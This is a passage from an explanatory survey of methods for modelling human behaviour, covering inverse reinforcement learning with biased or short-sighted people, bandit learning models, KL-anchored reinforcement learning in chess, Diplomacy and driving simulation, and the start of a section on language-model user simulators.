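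The comparison with chance exaggerates noisy rationality's failure, because most of the recorded actions consist of standing still. When Laidlaw and Dragan left those out, noisy rationality improved but still did worse than the other two methods, and the distribution over policies was slightly less accurate than the clone. In a second test, programs trained with partners drawn from the distribution cooperated better than programs trained with noisily rational partners. That test used a clone of human players as the partner, so it's less certain that real players would benefit.

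The method still assumes that people usually do fairly well, so it may not predict someone who plays very badly. It also depends on a reward that is clear in advance, such as the score in a cooking game, and everyday activities rarely have one.

### Putting the bias into the model

Another option is to describe the error itself. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) proposes the smallest change, which is to let the sensitivity β depend on the situation. A driver might have a β of 2 on a quiet street and 0.5 at a busy junction. If one road is better by 0.85, she takes it 85% of the time on the quiet street and 60% at the junction. This captures where she tends to go wrong, but still treats each mistake as independent of the last.

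Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, explicitly model two biases, false beliefs and plans that change over time. Their approach can explain why someone buys a gym membership and never uses it. An observer who assumes that her choices are consistent has to treat one of these decisions as a mistake or suppose that she likes paying for memberships, but allowing for hyperbolic discounting can explain both decisions.

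The observer considers combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases, and calculates how likely the observed choices would be under each combination. A commuter who always takes the slower road may prefer it, or she may wrongly believe that the other road is closed. Both explanations fit her past trips equally well, but they predict different reactions to a sign saying that the other road is open. The method can find only the biases included in the combinations it considers.

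A biased person's preferences can be easier to infer than a rational person's if the observer knows the bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which two rewards lie near a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her behaviour doesn't show her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she prefers, so an observer who knows she is an optimist can infer her preference from her direction.

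Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the biases from data instead of specifying them. They trained a neural network to imitate the way a person plans. This could lead to better inferences about the reward than assuming the wrong bias, but the network only approximated planning, and the loss from that approximation was much larger than the gain. They concluded that, at least for the foreseeable future, agents would need to combine learning from data with existing knowledge of human biases.

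A driver can also make mistakes because she doesn't notice something. If she passes very close to a parked lorry, standard inverse reinforcement learning infers that she doesn't mind being close to lorries. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) instead try to estimate from her actions what she tends to pay attention to. The difference matters for a car that can warn its driver, because a warning helps only if she hadn't seen the lorry. They tested their method on driving scenes recorded on real roads, but the drivers were reinforcement learning agents. The test therefore shows that the method works on complicated scenes, but not how well it works on people.

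### Looking a limited number of steps ahead

Standard inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that people take all future rewards into account. Suppose crossing a road takes two steps with a reward of −1 each and a third with a reward of 5. Someone who counts only the first two steps expects a total of −2 and stays on the pavement, while someone who counts all three expects +3 and crosses. A discount factor can't reproduce this cut-off exactly, because it shrinks distant rewards without reducing them to zero.

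The Google Maps study used the same ten-step limit for every driver and junction. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lets the limit vary with the situation, since earlier experiments suggest that people plan less far ahead in some conditions, such as under time pressure. Its method, SC-AIRL, extends adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which learns a reward by training a discriminator to distinguish human actions from a policy's.

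For each participant, SC-AIRL learns one reward and four policies that share it. Each policy adds up the reward over a different number of steps. The numbers are 2, 3, 5 and 10 in a road-crossing game, and 12, 16, 20 and 24 (2.4 to 4.8 seconds) in a highway game. The discriminator compares the participant's actions with actions from an equal mixture of the four policies.

Once this training ends, the program freezes the reward and the policies and trains a *router*, a small network that decides how much weight each policy gets in each situation:

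π(a | s) = Σ p(h | s) πₕ(a | s),

where h is the number of steps and p(h | s) is the router's weight for that policy. Suppose the 2-step policy waits at the kerb with a probability of 0.4 and the 10-step policy with a probability of 0.2. If the router gives them weights of 75% and 25%, the model waits with a probability of 0.35. The router's training makes the participant's recorded actions as probable as possible, just as cloning does.

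The number of steps is only a rough measure of how far ahead a person looks, so Kim and colleagues describe the inferred depth as a proxy for foresight. Each policy also learns to estimate the rewards beyond its limit. If those estimates were perfect, all four policies would get the same training signal. They differ because the estimates are imperfect and policies with shorter limits rely on them more.

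### How closely SC-AIRL matches people

The crossing data come from 52 people who played 5,803 rounds. They had 30 seconds to reach the far side of a map, and earned points for progress and speed but lost points if a car hit them. The highway data come from 47 people who played 4,089 rounds of an overtaking game, in which points rose with the square of the player's speed. These players drove recklessly, and 72% of rounds ended in a crash.

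Kim and colleagues held back 8 of the 40 shared crossing maps and 4 of the 22 traffic scenarios for testing. In the table, accuracy is how often the model's most probable action matched the participant's, and NLL is the negative log-likelihood. The outcome gap is the average difference between the success rates of a participant and her model, where success means reaching the far side or overtaking every car.

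| Model | Crossing: accuracy | NLL | Outcome gap | Highway: accuracy | NLL | Outcome gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.689 | 0.95 | 0.190 | 0.794 | 0.62 | 0.141 |
| Standard AIRL | 0.549 | 15.67 | 0.280 | 0.629 | 4.42 | 0.123 |
| SC-AIRL, weights fixed within a round | 0.617 | 1.66 | 0.188 | 0.675 | 1.74 | 0.128 |
| SC-AIRL | 0.647 | 1.58 | 0.178 | 0.718 | 1.51 | 0.119 |

SC-AIRL clearly improves on standard AIRL, but cloning predicts the next action better in both games. In the highway game, participants did nothing on 79.4% of steps, so a program that always predicted "do nothing" would match cloning's accuracy and beat SC-AIRL's.

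SC-AIRL's probabilities are poor too. A forecast that ignored the situation and used each action's overall frequency as its probability would have an NLL of about 0.77 on the highway and at most 1.27 in the crossing game. Both scores are better than SC-AIRL's, so SC-AIRL must sometimes give very little probability to what people did.

SC-AIRL's outcome gaps are slightly smaller than cloning's, but the crossing figures are noisy. Each participant played only eight test rounds, so even a model with exactly her success rate would have an expected gap of 0.122. For this reason, Kim and colleagues don't treat these gaps as differences between models. Averages over all participants are more informative, because much of the noise cancels out:

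| Crossing game | Reached the far side | Hit by a car |
|---|---|---|
| People | 52% | 45% |
| Cloning | 38% | 62% |
| SC-AIRL | 60% | 40% |
| Standard AIRL | 79% | 20% |

The clones were best at predicting single actions but had far more accidents than people, as one would expect if their errors accumulated. Standard AIRL crossed much more safely than people did. SC-AIRL came closest to the human rates, though it still succeeded somewhat more often than people. When the clones always took their most probable action instead of sampling from their probabilities, their success rate rose to 59%, about as close to the human rate as SC-AIRL's.

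The comparison with cloning isn't entirely fair, because all the AIRL methods also received part of the game's reward during training, while the clones had only the recorded actions. In the crossing game, this reward included a bonus for reaching the far side and a penalty for a collision. Some of SC-AIRL's advantage in outcomes may therefore come from the added reward. On the highway, even standard AIRL had a smaller outcome gap than cloning.

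Most of the improvement over standard AIRL doesn't come from adapting to the situation, either. Kim and colleagues tried simpler ways of using the same highway policies. These are the results from one training run:

| Highway model | Accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 0.624 | 4.39 |
| The 12-step policy alone | 0.651 | 2.69 |
| Four policies, equal weights | 0.688 | 1.53 |
| Four policies, best fixed weights | 0.694 | 1.51 |
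| Four policies, weights set by the router | 0.720 | 1.44 |

Mixing four policies in equal parts achieves nearly all of the reduction in NLL and two thirds of the gain in accuracy. One likely reason is that at least one of the four policies usually gives an action some probability, so the mixture rarely rules it out. The router still lowered the NLL for at least 40 of the 47 participants compared with equal or fixed weights.

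SC-AIRL and standard AIRL differed less in the rewards they learned than in their predictions. Their rewards had an average correlation of about 0.75 in the crossing game and 0.86 on the highway. Kim and colleagues examined ten combinations of position and distance from a car in the crossing game. Both rewards favoured moving forward over waiting in all ten, but participants waited more often than they moved forward in six. The participants' reluctance to step in front of a car therefore appears more in the policies, which take account of what happens next, than in the reward for a single step.

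Kim and colleagues also compared the inferred depth with questionnaire answers. More anxious participants varied their depth less in the crossing game, with a correlation of −0.30, but this was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for their game scores. On the highway, more impulsive participants increased their depth more when a car was close, with a correlation of 0.42 after the same adjustment. This is weak evidence about personality, because retraining the highway model produced a quite different ranking of participants by how much their depth changed.

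The main reason to infer a reward is to predict behaviour after the rules change, but this study tested the model only on new maps and traffic under the same rules. Researchers could test transfer by doubling the penalty for collisions or shortening the time limit, then comparing the model with people playing under the new rules. Kim and colleagues say they don't treat the learned reward as the participant's true reward or apply it to environments that work differently.

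### People as learners

All these models assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same throughout the record. Psychologists and neuroscientists, however, often study people who have to learn which choice is best. In a *bandit task*, a participant repeatedly chooses between options and finds out after each choice whether it was rewarded. Researchers model the participant as a reinforcement learner and estimate how she learns.

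Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits*, describe a basic model of this kind. The participant has a value x for each option, which starts at zero. After each choice, every value changes according to

new x = old x + α(βu − old x),

where u is 1 for an option that she chose and that paid off, and 0 for every other option. The *learning rate* α, between 0 and 1, sets how far a value moves in response to the latest result. Her next choice follows noisy rationality, with the probability of each option proportional to exp(x).

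The sensitivity β controls how much she explores. If the left option always gives a reward and she keeps choosing it, its value approaches β. With β = 2 she still tries the right option 12% of the time, and with β = 5 less than 1%.

Take a participant with α = 0.3 and β = 2. She chooses left and wins. The value of left becomes

0 + 0.3 × (2 − 0) = 0.6,

and right stays at 0, so her probability of choosing left again is e^0.6 / (e^0.6 + 1) = 65%. If she does choose left again and wins nothing, its value falls to 0.6 + 0.3 × (0 − 0.6) = 0.42, and the probability falls to 60%. In this model, the value of left would have dropped by the same amount if she had chosen right, because the values of unchosen options fade as well.

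To fit the model, a program searches for the α and β that make the participant's whole series of choices most probable. Here are three choices, with β fixed at 2:

| Choice | Did it pay? | Probability with α = 0.3 | Probability with α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | yes | 50% | 50% |
| Left | no | 65% | 83% |
| Right | not needed | 40% | 42% |
| Total negative log-likelihood | | 2.06 | 1.74 |

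The faster learning rate fits better because it makes both repeating a choice after a win and switching after a loss more likely. Three choices are far too few for a reliable estimate. After a single win, α = 0.3 with β = 2 and α = 0.6 with β = 1 both give left a value of 0.6 once multiplied by β. They differ only in how quickly that value fades, so the program needs a longer series of choices to distinguish them.

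The search for the best parameters can also fail. A win from k choices before the most recent one adds αβ(1 − α)ᵏ to the current value, which for α = 0.3 and β = 2 gives 0.6, 0.42, 0.29 and so on. This formula makes the fitting problem *non-convex*, so a program may settle on parameters that beat all similar ones but are not the best overall. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by requiring only that older wins never count more than newer ones, without fixing how quickly they fade. A program can reliably find the single best score for this easier problem. In their tests, this method did about as well as the best existing ones and took much less time.

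A fitted learning model can predict how someone will respond when the payoffs change. Suppose the left option has paid so often that its value is close to 2, and then it stops paying. With a learning rate of α = 0.3, four losses in a row reduce the probability of choosing left from 88% to 62%. A clone that ignores past results would keep predicting 88%. The learning model can make this prediction because the researcher sees every payoff and knows that the participant is trying to win.

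### Preferences that someone is still discovering

Outside the laboratory, an observer sees the choices but not the payoffs. A film service records which films a new customer watched, but not how much she enjoyed them. If she watched a romance last week, she may like romances or she may have been trying one out. In either case, standard inverse reinforcement learning treats her choice as evidence that she likes romances.

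Suppose she tries thrillers and romances equally often for her first 20 evenings, then settles into choosing thrillers 80% of the time. After 100 evenings she has watched 74 thrillers and 26 romances. With β = 1, the noisy-rationality estimate of the difference in reward is ln(74/26) = 1.05, but her settled choices alone would give ln(80/20) = 1.39. After 1,000 evenings the estimate is 1.35, because the first 20 evenings are then a small part of the record.

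Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the simple method of inferring the reward from overall frequencies works in the long run if the person's estimates of the rewards approach the true ones fast enough, her sensitivity stays fixed and known, and she has tried every option at least once. The observer's error then comes from the randomness of her choices and from her own mistakes about what she likes. If her total error grows only with the square root of the number of choices, the observer's average error shrinks towards zero.

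The weaker assumption mentioned earlier is that she is a *no-regret learner*, meaning that her average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can then guess that her latest choice is her favourite. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from acting on these guesses is at most 1 more than her own total loss from learning.

Assuming that a customer is a no-regret learner doesn't reveal how much she likes the options she doesn't choose. A customer who watches only thrillers may love them and hate everything else, or she may like all genres equally and have no reason to switch. In either case she couldn't do better by switching, so she counts as a no-regret learner. An observer who sees only her choices can't tell which case is true, however long the record is. The difference would matter if the service lost its thrillers, because the first kind of customer might cancel, while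 the second would happily watch something else.

Noisy rationality avoids this problem because she still sometimes chooses options she likes less. But it's a questionable description of a learner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that it doesn't model learning or exploration, and that someone who fitted it perfectly would have to know the exact value of every option. They leave learners with more realistic limits to future work. Their analysis also assumes that her tastes stay the same while she learns. If she gradually watches more thrillers, she may be discovering that she always liked them, or coming to like them more.

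## Reinforcement learning held close to human behaviour

A clone copies what people do, but it has few examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning lets an agent practise for as long as a simulator can run, but a reward for arriving safely doesn't teach it to drive the way people do. *Anchored reinforcement learning* combines the two by training the agent on a reward minus a penalty for departing from an *anchor policy*, a fixed policy learned from human data, usually by behaviour cloning.

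### Conventions that people do not share

In *self-play*, an agent trains with copies of itself as partners or opponents. This has worked extremely well in games such as chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss. If self-play fully converges in such a game, no opponent can exploit the policy, so it doesn't matter how people play.

Driving is different, because the best side of the road is the one everyone else uses. Suppose simulated drivers start by choosing sides at random, and slightly more than half happen to keep left. Keeping left then leads to fewer collisions, so training makes it more common until everyone does it. Another run could just as easily settle on keeping right. Both conventions earn the full reward in the simulator, but only one is safe in any given country.

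*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) demonstrated this result with ten agents driving around a grid. Over 20 training runs, some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right, and an agent earned less reward when moved into a group with the other convention. Lerer and Peysakhovich then trained an agent both to earn reward and to give high probability to a few recorded actions from the group it would join. Twenty recorded actions were enough for it to learn the correct side, though far too few for an agent trained only to copy them to learn to drive. The group consisted of trained agents, so the experiment doesn't show how much data an agent would need to learn human conventions.

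The board game Diplomacy has the same problem on a larger scale. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, all moving at once, and it is hard to win without help from others. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. It was superhuman in a two-player version of the game. In the seven-player version, one program based on human data did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, but one copy of DORA also did poorly against six programs based on human data.

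### The penalty and its solution

Let π₀(a) be the anchor's probability for action a, r(a) the value of the action, and λ the strength of the penalty. The agent looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a) r(a) − λ Σ π(a) ln [π(a)/π₀(a)].

The second sum is the KL divergence with the policy first, KL(policy‖anchor). Because the probabilities have to add up to 1, we attach a multiplier μ to that constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero gives

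r(a) − λ ln [π(a)/π₀(a)] − λ + μ = 0,

and therefore

π(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(a) exp(r(a)/λ) over all actions. Each action starts with the anchor's probability, which the formula multiplies by a factor that grows with the action's value. If the anchor gives every action the same probability, this is noisy rationality with a sensitivity of 1/λ. In a task with several steps, r(a) also includes the value of what follows, minus any later penalties.

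Suppose the anchor matches the commuter who takes route A on 70% of days, and the reward for route B is 1 higher. The policy then chooses A and B in the ratio (0.7/0.3) exp(−1/λ). At λ = 10 it takes A 68% of the time, and at λ = 1 it takes A 46% of the time. At λ = 0.1 it takes A about once in 9,400 days.

Even the 68% is slightly worse than the anchor as a model of her. If B is worth more because it is quicker, her recorded choices already reflect how much a quicker trip matters to her, so the reward counts it twice. A reward for something new isn't counted twice. For example, if a new toll on A has a value of −0.5 and λ is 1, the policy takes A 59% of the time, the same share that noisy rationality predicted.

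Real anchors imitate people imperfectly, so a reward can also bring a policy closer to human behaviour. Suppose chess players find a good move 80% of the time and otherwise blunder, but a clone that can't look ahead plays the good move only 60% of the time. If the blunder lowers the reward by 1, anchored learning with λ = 1 raises the probability of the good move to about 80%.

The formula also suggests how a little human data could settle which side of the road simulated drivers use. Suppose drivers earn 1 for passing each other safely and −1 for crashing, and the anchor keeps right 99% of the time. While the drivers choose at random, both sides earn the same on average, so the anchor determines which side they favour. But if everyone already kept left, a policy with λ = 0.1 would keep right less than once in a million meetings. A weak anchor can therefore determine which convention emerges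 early in training, even if it couldn't overturn an established one.

### Reversing the divergence

The penalty can also use the divergence with the anchor first, KL(anchor‖policy). Setting the derivative to zero now gives

r(a) + λ π₀(a)/π(a) = α,

and therefore

π(a) = λ π₀(a) / (α − r(a)),

where α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, set out both solutions. For the commuter, they give these shares for route A:

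| Penalty strength λ | Policy first | Anchor first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68% | 68% |
| 1 | 46% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 0.01% | 7% |
| 0.01 | practically 0% | 0.7% |

The direction of the KL penalty hardly matters when the penalty is strong. When it is weak, the share of the less valuable route shrinks in proportion to λ if the anchor comes first in the divergence, and exponentially if the policy comes first. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the two directions when training a language model on mathematics. Putting the policy first worked better, probably because putting the anchor first kept more variety than is useful for mathematics, though a model of people may need that variety.

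Neither direction of the penalty guarantees a realistic amount of variation. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a policy-first penalty never rules out an action that the anchor allows, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. But a policy that takes route A once in 9,400 days hardly differs from one that never takes it. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that, with the anchor first, a policy can still put nearly all its probability on one option if the difference in reward is large enough compared with λ.

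The two directions also affect unfamiliar actions differently. Suppose there is a third route, C, that the commuter has never taken and that is worth 1 more than B. If the anchor gives C a probability of zero, a policy-first penalty rules it out. An anchor-first penalty penalises the policy for taking probability away from A and B, wherever that probability goes. At λ = 1, the best policy under this penalty takes A, B and C on 35%, 30% and 35% of trips. In practice, a neural network rarely outputs exactly zero, so the difference is less absolute.

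An anchor-first penalty has the same effect as training the policy to clone the anchor in the situations the policy reaches. This resembles DAgger, except that the target actions come from the anchor, which is a clone of human behaviour, instead of from a person. The clone is always available, but its outputs are least reliable in situations that people never reached.

### From chess to Diplomacy

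AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, had already used a penalty of this kind to help it explore and to keep its strategies varied. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) had used one to model people more accurately. Its programs apply the penalty while planning each move and don't learn by reinforcement.

In chess, the anchors were early Maia networks, which clone players of a given rating. The program looks ahead with Monte-Carlo tree search, which mostly explores moves that seem good or to which the anchor gives high probability. Grill and colleagues showed that the resulting move frequencies approximately solve the anchor-first problem, so adjusting the search changes λ. Jacob and colleagues also tried this in Go, with a clone of professional players. The table shows how often each program's top choice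 matched the person's move.

| Players | Clone alone | Best penalty tested | Weakest penalty tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

The gains are small. In chess, planning helps most with predicting stronger players, who presumably plan more themselves, but too much planning makes the predictions worse than the clone's. Planning also makes up for the clone's weak play. The clone trained on players rated 1900 plays hundreds of rating points below them, while some versions with planning predicted people better than the clone did and won more than 85% of their games against it.

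Diplomacy players move simultaneously, so the program has to work out all seven players' policies together. It considers up to 30 likely actions for each player and repeatedly adjusts everyone's probabilities towards actions that do well against the others, with a policy-first penalty for departing from the human clone. With λ = 0.1, the program predicted human moves about as well as the clone did, and scored 1.4 times as much when playing against six copies of the clone. With λ = 0.001, it played better but predicted human moves less accurately, though it still beat planning without a penalty on both measures. DORA predicted only 29.1% of human orders, and a self-play program that started from human data predicted 37.8%.

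Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, added the reinforcement learning. Their program, Diplodocus, plays against itself, choosing moves by anchored planning and training its networks on the results. In each round of planning, it draws every player's λ at random from a range, to allow for some players who stick closely to human habits and others who care more about winning. It then chooses its own moves with a low λ.

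Diplodocus therefore contains a model of how people play, but its own policy is meant to do well against people, not to play as that model would. It did well in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human players. Each game had six people and one program, and the people didn't know which player was the program. An average player would score 14.3%.

| Program | Average score | Rank among 43 regular participants |
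|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, higher range of λ | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus, wider range of λ | 26% | 3 |
| Trained against a fixed human clone | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

The standard error was 3 or 4 percentage points for each program, so the tournament doesn't show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than the program trained against a clone. The result for DORA is more informative, because self-play had made it very strong in games against copies of itself.

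Bakhtin and colleagues also tracked, during training, how well the programs predicted human moves. Accuracy fell for DORA and for a similar program that had started as a clone of human play, while the version of Diplodocus with the higher range of λ stayed accurate as it became stronger. Training for reward alone therefore gradually moves a policy away from human behaviour, even when it starts there.

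### Half an hour of human driving

The Diplomacy programs had a large archive of human games. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) asked how little human data an anchor needs. They call their method *spiced self-play*.

They began by cloning human drivers from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of nine-second traffic recordings. From each recording, they used only the path of the Waymo car, which an expert drove by hand. They trained one clone on 200 recordings, which provide 30 minutes of driving, and others on 10 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours.

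They then froze each clone and trained a new policy from scratch, with copies of it controlling every car, cyclist and pedestrian in the simulator. Each agent received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, −1 for colliding or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. An anchor-first penalty with λ = 0.075 pulled the policy towards the clone in the situations the policy reached. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card and covered 20 billion steps of 0.1 seconds each, or about 63 years of driving.

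For the main test, the policy drove one car through 10,000 new scenes while every other road user followed its recorded path. A collision counted as the policy's fault if its car was moving towards a vehicle in front. The imitation model in the table is SMART, a larger network that learns to predict traffic and then trains further on its own rollouts.

| Method | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
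|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no anchor | none | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Spiced self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Spiced self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

With 30 minutes of data, spiced self-play had a third as many at-fault collisions as self-play without an anchor, and fewer than half as many as imitation with 52 days of data. More data did not clearly reduce at-fault collisions further. The imitation model actually used more than 52 days of data, because that figure counts one car per scene and the model learned from every car.

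The clone itself drove poorly. When the 30-minute clone controlled a single car among recorded traffic, it reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road in only 37% of scenes, compared with 97% for the policy anchored to it. The policy learned to drive through practice, and the anchor influenced its style. Without an anchor, the policy finished a trip in 3.8 seconds on average, because a discount factor makes an early reward worth more. With the anchor, it took 6.4 seconds, left larger gaps and gave way more often. Its position along the route was 5.6 metres from the human driver's on average, compared with 13.3 metres without the anchor.

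The at-fault collisions that remained with the anchor were also less severe. Of these, 2.0% changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23.3% without the anchor. The risk of serious injury rises substantially at that level.

Fewer at-fault collisions don't necessarily mean more human-like driving, so Cornelisse and colleagues also used the realism score from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. It compares the simulated agents' speeds, distances from one another and positions on the road with those in the recordings. Self-play without an anchor scored 0.680, the policy with a 30-minute anchor 0.725 and the imitation model trained on 52 days of data 0.755. More anchor data didn't raise the score. The imitation model drove more like humans than spiced self-play did, although it had more at-fault collisions.

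### Drivers who cannot react

The other drivers in the main test were recordings, so they couldn't brake or swerve in response to the policy. This can make a policy look worse than it is, because a recorded car may run into it from behind. Collisions that weren't the policy's fault rose from 0.6% without an anchor to 1.3% with the 30-minute anchor, perhaps because the anchored policy drove too slowly for the recorded traffic. The anchored policy also left the road more often. Collisions and departures from the road together total 3.4% with the anchor and 3.3% without it. The anchor's clearest benefits are therefore that the policy causes fewer collisions and that collisions are less severe.

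A policy can also learn to avoid recorded drivers without learning to deal with people. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies directly among recorded drivers. These policies had an at-fault collision rate of 0.2–0.3% in the recorded test, lower than that of spiced self-play, but the rate rose to 0.8–1.2% when copies of the same policy controlled every vehicle.

They also selected the 200 scenes in which the Waymo car's path crossed the most others. In these scenes, the policy with the 30-minute anchor caused collisions in 2.6% of runs, compared with 4.9% without an anchor and 2.7% for the imitation model, so its advantage over imitation had almost disappeared. When simple rule-following cars that could react replaced the recordings, the rates were 2.8% with the anchor and 3.8% without it. No one has tested the policy among human drivers on a road.

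The 30-minute figure also leaves out some of the human data. The simulator took its maps, starting positions and goals from up to 50,000 recordings, and each goal was the place where a real road user ended up. These data are easier to collect than detailed records of people's actions, but the method depends on them. With the same 30-minute anchor but only ten recorded scenes for practice, the at-fault collision rate was 14% instead of 0.7%. The study shows that a policy needs very few examples of human actions once it has many realistic scenes to practise in.

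### A larger anchor

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) had already anchored self-play to a much stronger model of human drivers, CAT-K, which is a version of SMART trained on the full Waymo dataset. CAT-K receives the whole scene and its history, while the policy receives only its current surroundings. For each situation in self-play, CAT-K gives a probability for every action, and a policy-first penalty pulls the policy towards those probabilities. Training took a billion steps, a twentieth as many as spiced self-play.

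| Method | Realism score | Metres from the recorded path |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no anchor | 0.710 | 12.7 |
| Self-play anchored to a small clone | 0.716 | 12.3 |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 4.1 |
| Imitation, CAT-K | 0.766 | 1.5 |

The distances are for the closest of several simulated runs. SPACeR recovers a little over half of the difference in realism between plain self-play and its anchor. Its policy is about 50 times smaller than CAT-K and simulates scenes roughly ten times as fast. The scores aren't directly comparable with those for spiced self-play, because the two studies used different simulators and tests, and in SPACeR's main experiment pedestrians and cyclists followed their recorded paths.

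Chang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the strength of the anchor, but their results suggest that strength isn't the only factor. An anchor with a tenth of the parameters scored only 0.636 for realism, yet the policy it produced scored 0.732 because practice let it correct the anchor's mistakes.

They also tried paying the agent a reward of ln π₀(a), the log of the anchor's probability for the action it took. This seems close to the penalty, but it leaves out an important part. Minus the KL divergence with the policy first is

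−Σ π(a) ln π(a) + Σ π(a) ln π₀(a),

which is the policy's entropy plus the average of that reward. Without the entropy term, a policy anchored to the 70/30 commuter earns most by always taking A. In the driving experiments, adding this reward to the reward for reaching a goal lowered realism from 0.70 to 0.69, while adding the KL penalty instead raised it to 0.73. Once the penalty was in place, they could remove the reward for reaching the goal, keep only the penalties for collisions and leaving the road, and get 0.74.

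Small differences in the realism score are weak evidence about which policy drives more like a person, because the score can be lower for plausible driving and higher for copying sensor errors. In one scene, the recorded driver turned into a car park, while SPACeR's car drove straight on along the road. This lowered SPACeR's score, though another driver might well have done the same. Where sensor errors made a recorded car appear to collide or leave the road, agents that repeated the error scored higher.

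## What to reward when a language model speaks or acts as a person

A simulated driver can earn a reward for reaching its goal without a crash, while an anchor keeps its driving style human. Most conversations have no such goal, so anyone who trains a *user simulator*, a model that plays the human side of an interaction with an AI system, has to decide what counts as a good imitation. Researchers have rewarded models for giving high probability to the person's actual words, for saying something similar, and for writing replies that pass for the person's own. They have also had a critic write what is wrong with a reply, then trained the model to produce the improved version without the criticism as input. The scorer or critic is usually a *judge model*, a language model that assesses another model's output.

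### One reply, four verdicts

In a short exchange that Wang and colleagues reproduce from their training data, a person asks a chatbot where rain comes from. The chatbot explains and offers to say more about the water cycle. The person then writes "is it safe to drink the rain", while the model being trained to imitate the person writes "What is the water cycle?" The table adds three invented replies and gives the verdict each signal is designed to produce.

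| Reply | Actual words | Similarity | Passing for the person | Written criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is it safe to drink the rain" | accept | accept | accept | nothing to fix |
| "can i drink rainwater" | reject | accept | accept | little to fix |
| "why does rain smell nice" | reject | reject | accept | little to fix |
| "What is the water cycle?" | reject | reject | doubtful | "change the subject to something practical" |
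| A paragraph of thanks that ends by asking if rainwater is safe | reject | mostly accept | reject | "much too long and polite" |

The first signal is less strict than it looks, because it scores only the probability that the model gives to the real reply, not the replies that the model writes. Over thousands of conversations, the model can raise that probability only by learning what sort of thing people say and how they say it. The signals differ most on the third reply. The person could easily have asked about the smell of rain but didn't, and only the last two signals can reward a reply like that.

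### Making the real reply more probable

Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) compared the first two signals in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*. They used DailyDialog, a collection of short two-person conversations that people wrote to reflect everyday talk. They cut each conversation at every turn to get 76,052 training examples, each containing the conversation so far and the next line. The model was Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, which has only 3 billion parameters.

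The simplest way to train on the real words is behaviour cloning, which for language models usually goes by the name of supervised fine-tuning. Gandhi and colleagues also wanted the model to reason in writing before it replied. Nobody recorded what the speakers were thinking, so the method treats the reasoning as a hidden variable. Let x be the conversation so far, y the real reply and z a possible thought. The probability of the real reply is its average over all thoughts:

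p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) p(y | x, z).

There are far too many possible thoughts to add up. But the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, a fact known as Jensen's inequality, so

ln p(y | x) ≥ Σ p(z | x) ln p(y | x, z).

Call the right-hand side L. The program can estimate L by sampling a few thoughts, and raising L raises a floor under the quantity it cares about. Changing the model's parameters affects both factors in the sum, so the product rule gives

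∇L = Σ p(z | x) ∇ln p(y | x, z) + Σ ln p(y | x, z) ∇p(z | x).

Replacing ∇p with p ∇ln p turns the second sum into an average over sampled thoughts as well:

∇L = E[∇ln p(y | x, z)] + E[(ln p(y | x, z) − b) ∇ln p(z | x)].

The constant b makes no difference on average, because the probabilities of all thoughts add up to 1, but it reduces the noise. In practice, the program compares each thought with the others in a group of 16, as GRPO does.

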